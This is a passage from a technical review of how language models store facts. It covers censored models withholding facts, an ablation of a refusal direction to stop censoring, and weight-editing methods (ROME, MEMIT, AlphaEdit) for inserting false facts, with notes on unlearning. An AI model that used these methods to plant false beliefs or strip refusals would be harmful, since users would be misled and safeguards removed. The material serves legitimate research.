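so a positive margin means that the model finds the true statement more probable than every false one. Qwen3-8B-Base preferred the true statement for 8 of 9 neutral items, 2 of 9 pointed ones, 3 of 8 accusatory ones and 1 of 5 provocative ones.

Sanchez interprets this as one body of knowledge that the model expresses or suppresses depending on how charged the wording is. The examples don't support that, because they change the facts as well as the wording. The neutral item on Tiananmen concerns the use of troops against protesters in 1989, while the provocative one concerns censorship of the subject today, and the model may know the first fact better. The margin also sums log-probabilities over all tokens without correcting for length, which penalizes longer statements. The measurements come from a base model, so later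 chat training can't explain them.

The same study added a small trainable module after the last layer. After the module was trained on 15 of the facts, the model ranked the true statement first for 11% to 39% of the 16 remaining facts, depending on the module's design and the model's size. Sanchez compares this with 6.5% without the module. But the 8B base model had preferred the true statement for 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%, and random selections from those facts should average about the same. If 45% is the right comparison, the module made the model perform worse on the facts left out of training.

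Clearer evidence comes from changing the language of the question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine open models. One of them, GLM-Z1-9B, gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Its weights clearly contained relevant information when it refused, although that information may have been harder to retrieve from a Chinese prompt.

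Frank also shows why counting refusals can miss withheld facts. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the Chinese prompts, while two newer Qwen models refused none. But the newer models' answers were no more informative, and an automated judge gave them the highest possible score for following the official account.

### From a correct answer to a stored fact

The argument that censored models withhold facts assumes that if a model sometimes answers correctly, it must hold the fact, and training must have caused its wrong answers. This fails if the correct answers were lucky guesses. One reference fact in the study by Casademunt and colleagues is that people use candles to remember the Tiananmen protests. A model could guess this from general information about memorials, but it could hardly guess another fact on the list, the image of the lone man known as Tank Man.

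Asking ten times makes guesses more likely to succeed. If a model has a probability $q$ of guessing a fact in any one answer, its chance of stating the fact at least once in ten independent answers is

$$1 - (1-q)^{10}$$

With $q = 0.1$, this is 65%. The fact would count as recovered unless other answers contradicted it at least as often. The choice of questions adds to the problem. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that produced both true and false answers over questions the models always refused, but a model that is merely unsure also gives mixed answers.

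Guessing can't easily explain the whole result, however. With the best technique, the share of facts the smaller Qwen model recovered nearly tripled, while the share it mostly contradicted fell by more than half. If the technique had only made the model say more, we would expect more wrong statements too. Control questions about invented events would help measure how much guessing remains, because any "fact" recovered there would have to be a guess.

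The choice of reference model also affects how to interpret the facts that no technique recovered. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference facts. Qwen may never have learned some of them, and others may be wrong even though another model checked them. The unrecovered share, 14% for the larger Qwen model and 27% for the smaller one, therefore does not measure how much the models still withhold. The list would also miss any fact stored in Qwen but not in GPT-4.1-mini.

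Developers may also have filtered some facts out of the training data. A model trained on filtered text could repeat the official account because the text contained no other. Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility for historical subjects, where DeepSeek's reasoning and answers agreed closely even though about a quarter of the prompts triggered censorship. Comparing base and chat models on the same facts would help separate the two explanations. If the base model reliably states a fact and the chat model does not, chat training must have caused the difference. If neither states it, the fact may have been missing from the training data.

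A failed attempt to recover a fact can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't hold it. Frank tried to stop Qwen3-8B from censoring its answers by removing a direction that separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. The model stopped refusing, but it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and other unrelated events, and only about 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the subject is entangled with the signal for censoring it.

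A simpler possibility is that the model still holds the facts about Tiananmen but can no longer identify the subject of the question. The direction came from comparing prompts about sensitive subjects with prompts about other subjects, so it may have helped the model identify the subject. The intervention also went beyond removing the direction and pushed the vectors the opposite way. Either effect could have prevented the model from identifying the subject.

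## How methods for editing weights change a fact

Chat training changes how a model handles whole classes of questions. Knowledge editing aims more narrowly to change one triple $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$ and leave everything else as it was. For example, an edit could change the location of the Golden Gate Bridge to Florida, which would be the new object $o^*$.

People would use editing to update outdated facts, but researchers mostly test it by inserting false ones. Before the edit, the model gives the false answer a very low probability, so it can't pass the test by luck.

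### Efficacy, generalization and locality

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model answers the editing prompt with the new object. Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases of that prompt, such as "To see the Golden Gate Bridge, you would travel to the state of". Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the edit does not damage the model's answer. For example, the model should still place Alcatraz in California.

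No single measure is enough to judge an edit. An edit can get perfect efficacy and generalization by making the model answer "Florida" to everything, or perfect locality by changing nothing. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three measures in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. They also check the fluency of the model's text, because a damaged model may repeat the new object over and over.

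Studies use these names for tests of different strictness. On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) requires the model to generate the new answer exactly.

Locality is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset that many editing studies use. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were consistent with the dataset's on only 33% of them. An edit can't damage a fact that the model never held, so the other two-thirds are of little use for measuring locality. Even when the model agreed with the dataset, its wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time.

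A more lenient measure feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how many of the tokens it predicts. This gave 40.6% on questions where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the rest, so it hardly separates facts the model holds from facts it doesn't. Once the model has seen "Massachusetts", it can guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with its earlier self instead. For an unrelated question $q$, they measure

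$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_{\theta}(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta'}(q)\big)$$

where $f_\theta(q)$ is the distribution over the next token before the edit and $f_{\theta'}(q)$ is the distribution afterwards. It is zero if the edit changed nothing there, and it does not depend on what the dataset considers correct.

### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues followed up causal tracing with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, $W_{\text{out}}$, as a linear associative memory. The key is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations, $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, and the value is the layer's output, $W_{\text{out}}k$. This differs from the account by Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron has its own key.

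The first step is to choose a layer. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers chose layer 18, near the centre of the range of layers where restoring feed-forward outputs had helped most in causal tracing. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, in which case changing one layer would be enough.

Next, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject. It runs the model on several short random texts $x_j$, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the activations at the name's last token:

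$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Averaging makes the key less dependent on what comes before the name. Without the random texts, the combined score for ROME's edits fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The bridge's name comes before the relation, so the layer receives much the same key for every question about the bridge. The new value therefore has to supply the new state without changing anything else the layer contributes about the bridge.

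To find this value, ROME keeps all the weights fixed and searches for a vector $z$ to put in place of the layer's output at the name's last token:

$$v_* = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} -\log P_{z}(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and $p'$ is "The Golden Gate Bridge is a". The first term rewards a high probability for "Florida". The second penalises changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the bridge is, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The second term does not always prevent such changes. After ROME changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had long used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

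The last step writes the pair into the matrix. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values that the layer already stores. We want a new matrix $W'$ that disturbs them as little as possible but returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

Suppose that training has left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, and the condition for the new matrix becomes $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. If we subtract the first equation from the second and write $C$ for $KK^\top$, the unknown values $V$ cancel:

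$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into $W'k_* = v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The cancellation makes the method practical, because nobody can list the values a layer stores. ROME needs only $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. They took keys from every kind of token, not just names.

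### What C does

For any key $x$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$W'x - Wx = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}x}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The vector in front is the same for every input, and the fraction sets how much of it the layer adds. The fraction equals 1 for the bridge's own key and would ideally be 0 for every other key. Li and colleagues describe editing this way, as a combination of something to write and an "address" that determines which inputs receive it.

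If $C$ were the identity matrix, the fraction would depend only on the dot product of $x$ and $k_*$. But the keys in a real layer may share large components that have little to do with any particular subject. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the components that are typically large in keys from ordinary text, so the address depends more on what is distinctive about the bridge's key.

### The edit on a two-by-two memory

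The small memory described earlier can show the effect. It stores the bridge with key (1, 0) and the Everglades with key (0, 1), and its outputs give a score for California followed by a score for Florida. Its matrix is the identity, and so is $C$. To move the bridge to Florida, we set $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

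The bridge now returns (0, 1), which is Florida. The Everglades still return (0, 1), because their key is at right angles to the bridge's. The Hollywood Sign's key, (0.6, 0.8), is not at right angles to the bridge's, so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

The memory already gave Florida, wrongly, as the sign's location, so its top answer stays the same after the edit. A locality test that looked only at the top answer would show no damage. But if a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, Florida's probability would rise from 55% to 80%, and comparing the distributions before and after the edit would reveal the change.

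Now suppose that we also want to preserve the sign's original output, and that its key appears in the text as often as the other two. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&1.64\end{pmatrix} \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}0.82\\-0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

and the change to the matrix is about $(-1, 1)^\top(1, -0.29)$. The bridge still moves all the way to Florida. Each of the sign's two scores shifts by 0.37 instead of 0.6, but the Everglades, which had not moved before, now shift by 0.29. So $C$ doesn't prevent damage here. It spreads the damage over the stored keys so that the sum of squared changes is as small as possible, in this case 0.44 instead of 0.72.

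ROME came close to meeting all three goals at once in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 CounterFact records, making one edit at a time. Efficacy was 100% and generalization was 96.4%, while locality fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. The edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's stored location for the Space Needle does not change its answer to a prompt for Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that answer would need a separate edit.

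### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It collects the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values in $V_1$, and looks for one change $\Delta$ that serves them all:

$$\text{minimise } \|(W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

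The columns of $K_0$ are the old keys. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1} \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is the gap between what the layer returns for the new keys and what it should return. $C_0$ plays the same part as $C$ in ROME. It is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the old keys count.

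As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only brings the output close to it. In the small memory with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the bridge's value halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), a tie between the two states. With a quarter of that weight on the old keys, the value would reach (0.2, 0.8). MEMIT's inexact fit probably explains why ROME generalised better to paraphrases when the number of edits was small.

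MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a vector $z$ that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream vector at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3, and each edit closes part of the gap between the current vector and $z$. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, MEMIT runs the model again after each edit.

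With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalization, while locality fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in succession gave about 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing randomly between the old and new objects.

The calculation took more than seven hours, mostly because the researchers searched for each fact's vector separately. MEMIT also did worse on some relations than on others. The sport an athlete plays was hard for every method in the comparison to change.

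### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that other facts use

MEMIT's update is a trade-off between storing new facts and preserving old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid that trade-off by allowing only weight changes that don't affect the outputs for a chosen set of old keys.

If a direction is at right angles to every column of $K_0$, a change that responds only to that direction adds nothing to the outputs for those keys. Such directions make up the null space. To find them, AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero. If these are the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ projects any vector onto the null space. For any change $\Delta$,

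$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the old keys keep their values, however large the change is. The objective no longer needs a term for the old facts, and the solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to keep, and the identity matrix $I$ comes from a term that keeps the change small.

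In the two-by-two memory, suppose we protect only the Hollywood Sign. The direction at right angles to its key (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, −0.6), and projecting the bridge's key onto it gives (0.64, −0.48). This points in the same direction as (1, −0.75). In the ideal case, without the term that keeps the change small, the edit is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

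The bridge returns (0, 1), as intended, and the sign still returns exactly (0.6, 0.8), because $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. But the Everglades, which we didn't protect, now return (0.75, 0.25), so their stored location has changed to California. Protecting them as well would make the edit impossible, because the two protected keys would span both dimensions and leave no direction free.

The three methods are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out one objective with one weight for the new facts and another for the old. Letting the first weight grow without limit gives ROME's exact insertion, and letting the second grow without limit confines the change to the null space, as in AlphaEdit. In the small memory, ROME's change likewise approaches $(-1, 1)^\top(1, -0.75)$ as the sign appears more often in the text.

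A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but AlphaEdit is typically used to protect 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia facts. With so many keys, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any below 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys, which may not include one for a neighbouring landmark.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalization, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit's locality was also better, at 67.9% compared with MEMIT's 51.6%, but it was still below the unedited model's 89.5%. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same results. It also reports that locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0% on Llama 3.2 1B, and that AlphaEdit's protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

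### Fine-tuning, learned editors and external memories

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement all change the model's original weights. For one token, a fine-tuning step adds an outer product of an error signal $\delta$ and the layer's input $u$. This has the same form as ROME's update, but it uses the key $u$ itself instead of $C^{-1}k_*$, so it doesn't reduce the change along directions that other keys use.

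Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning. Both trained a single feed-forward matrix, but only one limited how far each weight could move. A later approach, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on many generated texts in which the new fact is true.

A learned editor is a second network trained to make edits. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), turns the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a more targeted change to the weights. A full gradient has as many entries as the weight matrix, so MEND works with the two vectors $\delta$ and $u$ instead. An edit takes about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but the editor first needs hours or days of training. MEND also alters the model's original weights, usually in several of the last layers.

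The table shows the results for single edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

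Every method except ROME did badly on paraphrases, on neighbouring subjects or on both. After the ordinary version of MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. Training MEND on CounterFact improved its results on paraphrases, but its edits then changed the answers for nearly all the neighbouring subjects too. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $C$, because the methods changed different layers and calculated their updates in different ways.

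An external memory leaves the original weights as they are. GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), adds a list of entries to one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. When the vector entering the layer lies within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that entry's value. Otherwise the layer works as before.

To make an edit, GRACE looks for the nearest existing key. If none is close, it adds an entry and trains a value that produces the new answer. If one is close and its entry has the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it splits the region between them.

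This protects other facts well but often misses paraphrases, because their vectors can fall outside the radius. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, GRACE had a locality of 97.2% on CounterFact, but the model edited with GRACE gave the new answer to only 0.3% of rephrased requests. Their own method, ALOE, adds trained addresses and new outputs inside a feed-forward layer while keeping the original matrix. It had high efficacy and locality in every test, but generalization was only 22–47%. ALOE's gates, which let an edit through, opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests and to 0.06 for rephrased ones.

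GRACE and ALOE both keep every weight that produced "California". Deleting the added entry or output brings the old answer back, so these methods suppress the fact but do not remove it.

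## Whether knowing a fact's location helps to edit or erase it

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. Their choice assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If so, editing a particular fact should work best at the layers where tracing locates it, and unlearning should work best when it changes the weights that hold the fact.

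### Editing where tracing finds the fact

Hase and colleagues tested the first prediction on the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to insert a false object for each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the gain in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

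If an edit raises the probability of "Florida" from 1% to 98%, the score is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer, divided by the probability that the noise removed (IE/TE). In the Space Needle example, the indirect effect is 0.499 and the total effect is 0.922, so the ratio is 0.54.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked, if anything, slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing only after averaging each over many facts, which can't show whether the two agree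 for a particular fact.

The lack of relationship between localization and editing success is unlikely to be entirely due to rewrite scores being too high to vary much. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so the choice of layer may explain differences in scores mostly because ROME fails at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, facts from zsRE or another localization method.

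A fact's location might still matter for other kinds of change. Inserting a false object doesn't have to involve the stored fact, but erasing a fact seems to. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task.

| Variant | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing Reversal | Ordinary | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Ordinary | Lower the probability of the true answer |
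| Fact Amplification | Ordinary | Raise the probability of the true answer |
| Fact Forcing | Noise hides the subject | Raise the probability of the true answer |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tests ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on each variant of the editing problem. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and adding the tracing effect raised this by at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most for fine-tuning in Fact Forcing, the variant most like causal tracing, since both have to produce the true answer when the model can't identify the subject. For the other variants, including Fact Erasure, tracing added at most about 1.5 points. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

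Hase and colleagues think causal tracing does show where a model carries information during a run, but that this need not be the best place to change the weights. Their evidence covers short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also count Fact Erasure as successful when the true answer becomes improbable, which measures suppression but doesn't test removal.

### Why an edit elsewhere can work

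Suppose layers 16–20 add 5 to the score of "California". ROME's search can find a vector at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the score of "Florida". The model then answers "Florida", even though layers 16–20 still add 5 to "California". Alternatively, the new vector might change the input to those layers so that they no longer retrieve "California". In both cases, the weights in layers 16–20 don't change.

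Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues later found fit this idea. But Hase and colleagues also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it ought to matter where information enters the residual stream.

If edits work at almost any layer, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact is stored at the edited layer. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time at the layer that holds the fact and 96% of the time at other layers. A success then multiplies the odds that the fact is at the edited layer by only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03.

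A comparison with random locations can also mislead, as Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an older chat model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head and picked the 16 whose probes best separated truthful answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads control truthfulness.

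But the directions came from the same activations as the probes, which gave the chosen heads an advantage. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change for each set of heads. Training the chosen heads worked about as well as training all 1,024, but training a random set of 16 often worked just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and each trained alone, 5 matched the result of training all 1,024, and none of those 5 had a high probe accuracy.

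The same problem affects the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues identified in BERT. Their editing formula failed when applied to random neurons, but a better edit might have worked there too. However, truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than recalling one fact, so a single fact could still have a narrower location.

### The same location in a different kind of model

Researchers developed locate-then-edit methods for models that generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over several steps. The computation at each token can use the tokens before and after it, so at "Bridge", the end of the subject, it can depend on the words that express the relation. The end of the subject might therefore no longer be the right place to edit.

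In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, each with a left-to-right model of similar size. In all four models, causal tracing found the main effect in the early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair held with similar confidence. Edits with MEMIT also worked best at the subject's last token. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring how well the edits worked.

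Knowing a fact's location did not guarantee a successful edit. The table shows how often the edited model produced the new answer, for 200 facts at each answer length.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

CounterFact hides this weakness because about 98% of its new answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary.

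The failures occurred because MEMIT searched for the new value using only a fully blank answer. But when the model writes "Inter Miami" as a footballer's new team, it may fill in one word first and then have to predict the other from a partly completed answer. Park and Jo took four-token edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly when all four were blank. When they filled in the correct first token, the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 53% of cases.

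Including partly completed answers in the search raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The edits were made to the same layers as before, so location had been a useful guide, and most of the shortfall came from what the edit wrote to those layers.

### Unlearning at the right location

Knowing where a fact is stored could matter more for erasing it than for editing it, because an edit only has to outweigh the old fact, while erasure must leave nothing behind that makes the fact easier to relearn. Several unlearning methods therefore train only the weights that seem to store the fact, which should also protect the model's other knowledge.

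Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first compared three of these localization methods with random selection. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors, and restricted unlearning to 10% of the value vectors, the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. Random selection balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods, in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

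The methods might have picked the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted facts in a known location. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the facts it should forget while changing only a random 10% of the value vectors across the whole model. They then ran unlearning on either the same 10% or a different random 10%. With four unlearning objectives and two models, they found no significant difference in results between the true location and the random one (all p-values were above 0.3).

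They also trained each region to make every feed-forward layer's output match what it was before the model learned the planted facts. Training the random region achieved this about as well as training the true one. This is possible because a layer's output is a sum over its neurons. If one neuron adds 1 to the score of "California", another neuron that is active on the same prompt can be trained to subtract 1. But a prompt that activated only the first neuron would still raise the score of "California".

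This study mainly measured the models' outputs, such as how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest. The results are good evidence that suppressing a fact doesn't depend on changing the weights that hold it, but they don't show that training a random region removes the fact.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known parts of a model. Their localization score identified those parts almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the part that held a fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. Training small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, worked better for 35 of the 36, so the best choice barely depended on where the fact was stored. This resembles the result for GPT-J, where some layers were better to edit regardless of the fact.

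### Evidence that location can help

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the choice of localization method matters. Causal tracing measures effects on the output, so it may favour components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Changing those components could leave the fact in the vector representing the subject, where a different kind of prompt might still retrieve it. They propose instead changing the feed-forward layers that look up the fact.

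They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose fastest. For CounterFact, they used activation patching to find the components that extract the answer, and then the feed-forward layers that send information to those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components to give a new answer, and trained the same number of weights whether they had selected the lookup layers, components found by causal tracing, or random components.

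The differences were largest when the test was worded differently from the edit. On multiple-choice questions about edited athletes, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others did. Guo and colleagues also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

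Probes gave similar results. The original sport could still be decoded from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less accurately after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the lookup layers, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose them. The relearning result doesn't have that bias, but it comes from one task with only three sports, so some of the recovery could be guessing. On CounterFact, relearning recovered almost nothing after any of the edits, so it didn't distinguish between the methods.

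These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who compared two regions that were each scattered through every part of the model. Each region included early and late layers, so they could not determine whether changing the lookup stage works better than changing the extraction stage. Guo and colleagues compared those stages, and also used tests that can distinguish some forms of suppression from removal.

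Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined a known location with a test of recovery. They planted personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They assigned each group of people its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, and training on that group's details changed only those weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the changes to the weights distinguished the planted location from the rest of the model.

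The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Yet its outputs showed nearly as much forgetting as those of an "oracle" that changed only the correct weights. The gap widened after further training on other people's details, and the oracle's model revealed the fewest of the forgotten addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

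This supports the idea that location can matter for removal even when it makes little difference to the model's answers. But the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. A closer test would apply the oracle's objective to an equally large set of randomly chosen weights and then compare how much each model relearns. An oracle also wouldn't be available for an ordinary model, where training can change every weight and, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, a fact may not have a narrow location.

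## What remains of the old fact after an edit

After ROME changes one matrix so that the model places the Golden Gate Bridge in Florida, the model may have lost the bridge's association with California, or it may have kept that association but give Florida a higher score. The efficacy and generalization metrics can't distinguish these cases because they measure only which answer scores higher.

### When the old answer returns

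Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but goes back to the old one when certain text is added before the prompt. They tried three kinds of added text, which for the bridge would be a short Wikipedia summary about California, the word "California" repeated several times, and the question "Is the Golden Gate Bridge in California?"

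Let $x$ be the ordinary prompt, $a$ the added text and $f'$ the edited model. The two measures are

$$\text{OM} = \mathbb{E}\big[f'(a \oplus x) = o\big] \qquad \text{OP} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. OM is the share of prompts on which the old answer returns. OP is the share on which the old answer is again more probable than the new one, even if a third answer beats both.

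The table gives OM for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact facts. It includes r-ROME, a revised version of ROME, and PMET, another locate-then-edit method.

| Editing method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| r-ROME | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
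| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

OP was at most about 5 percentage points higher than OM. Without the added text, every method had an efficacy of about 95% or more.

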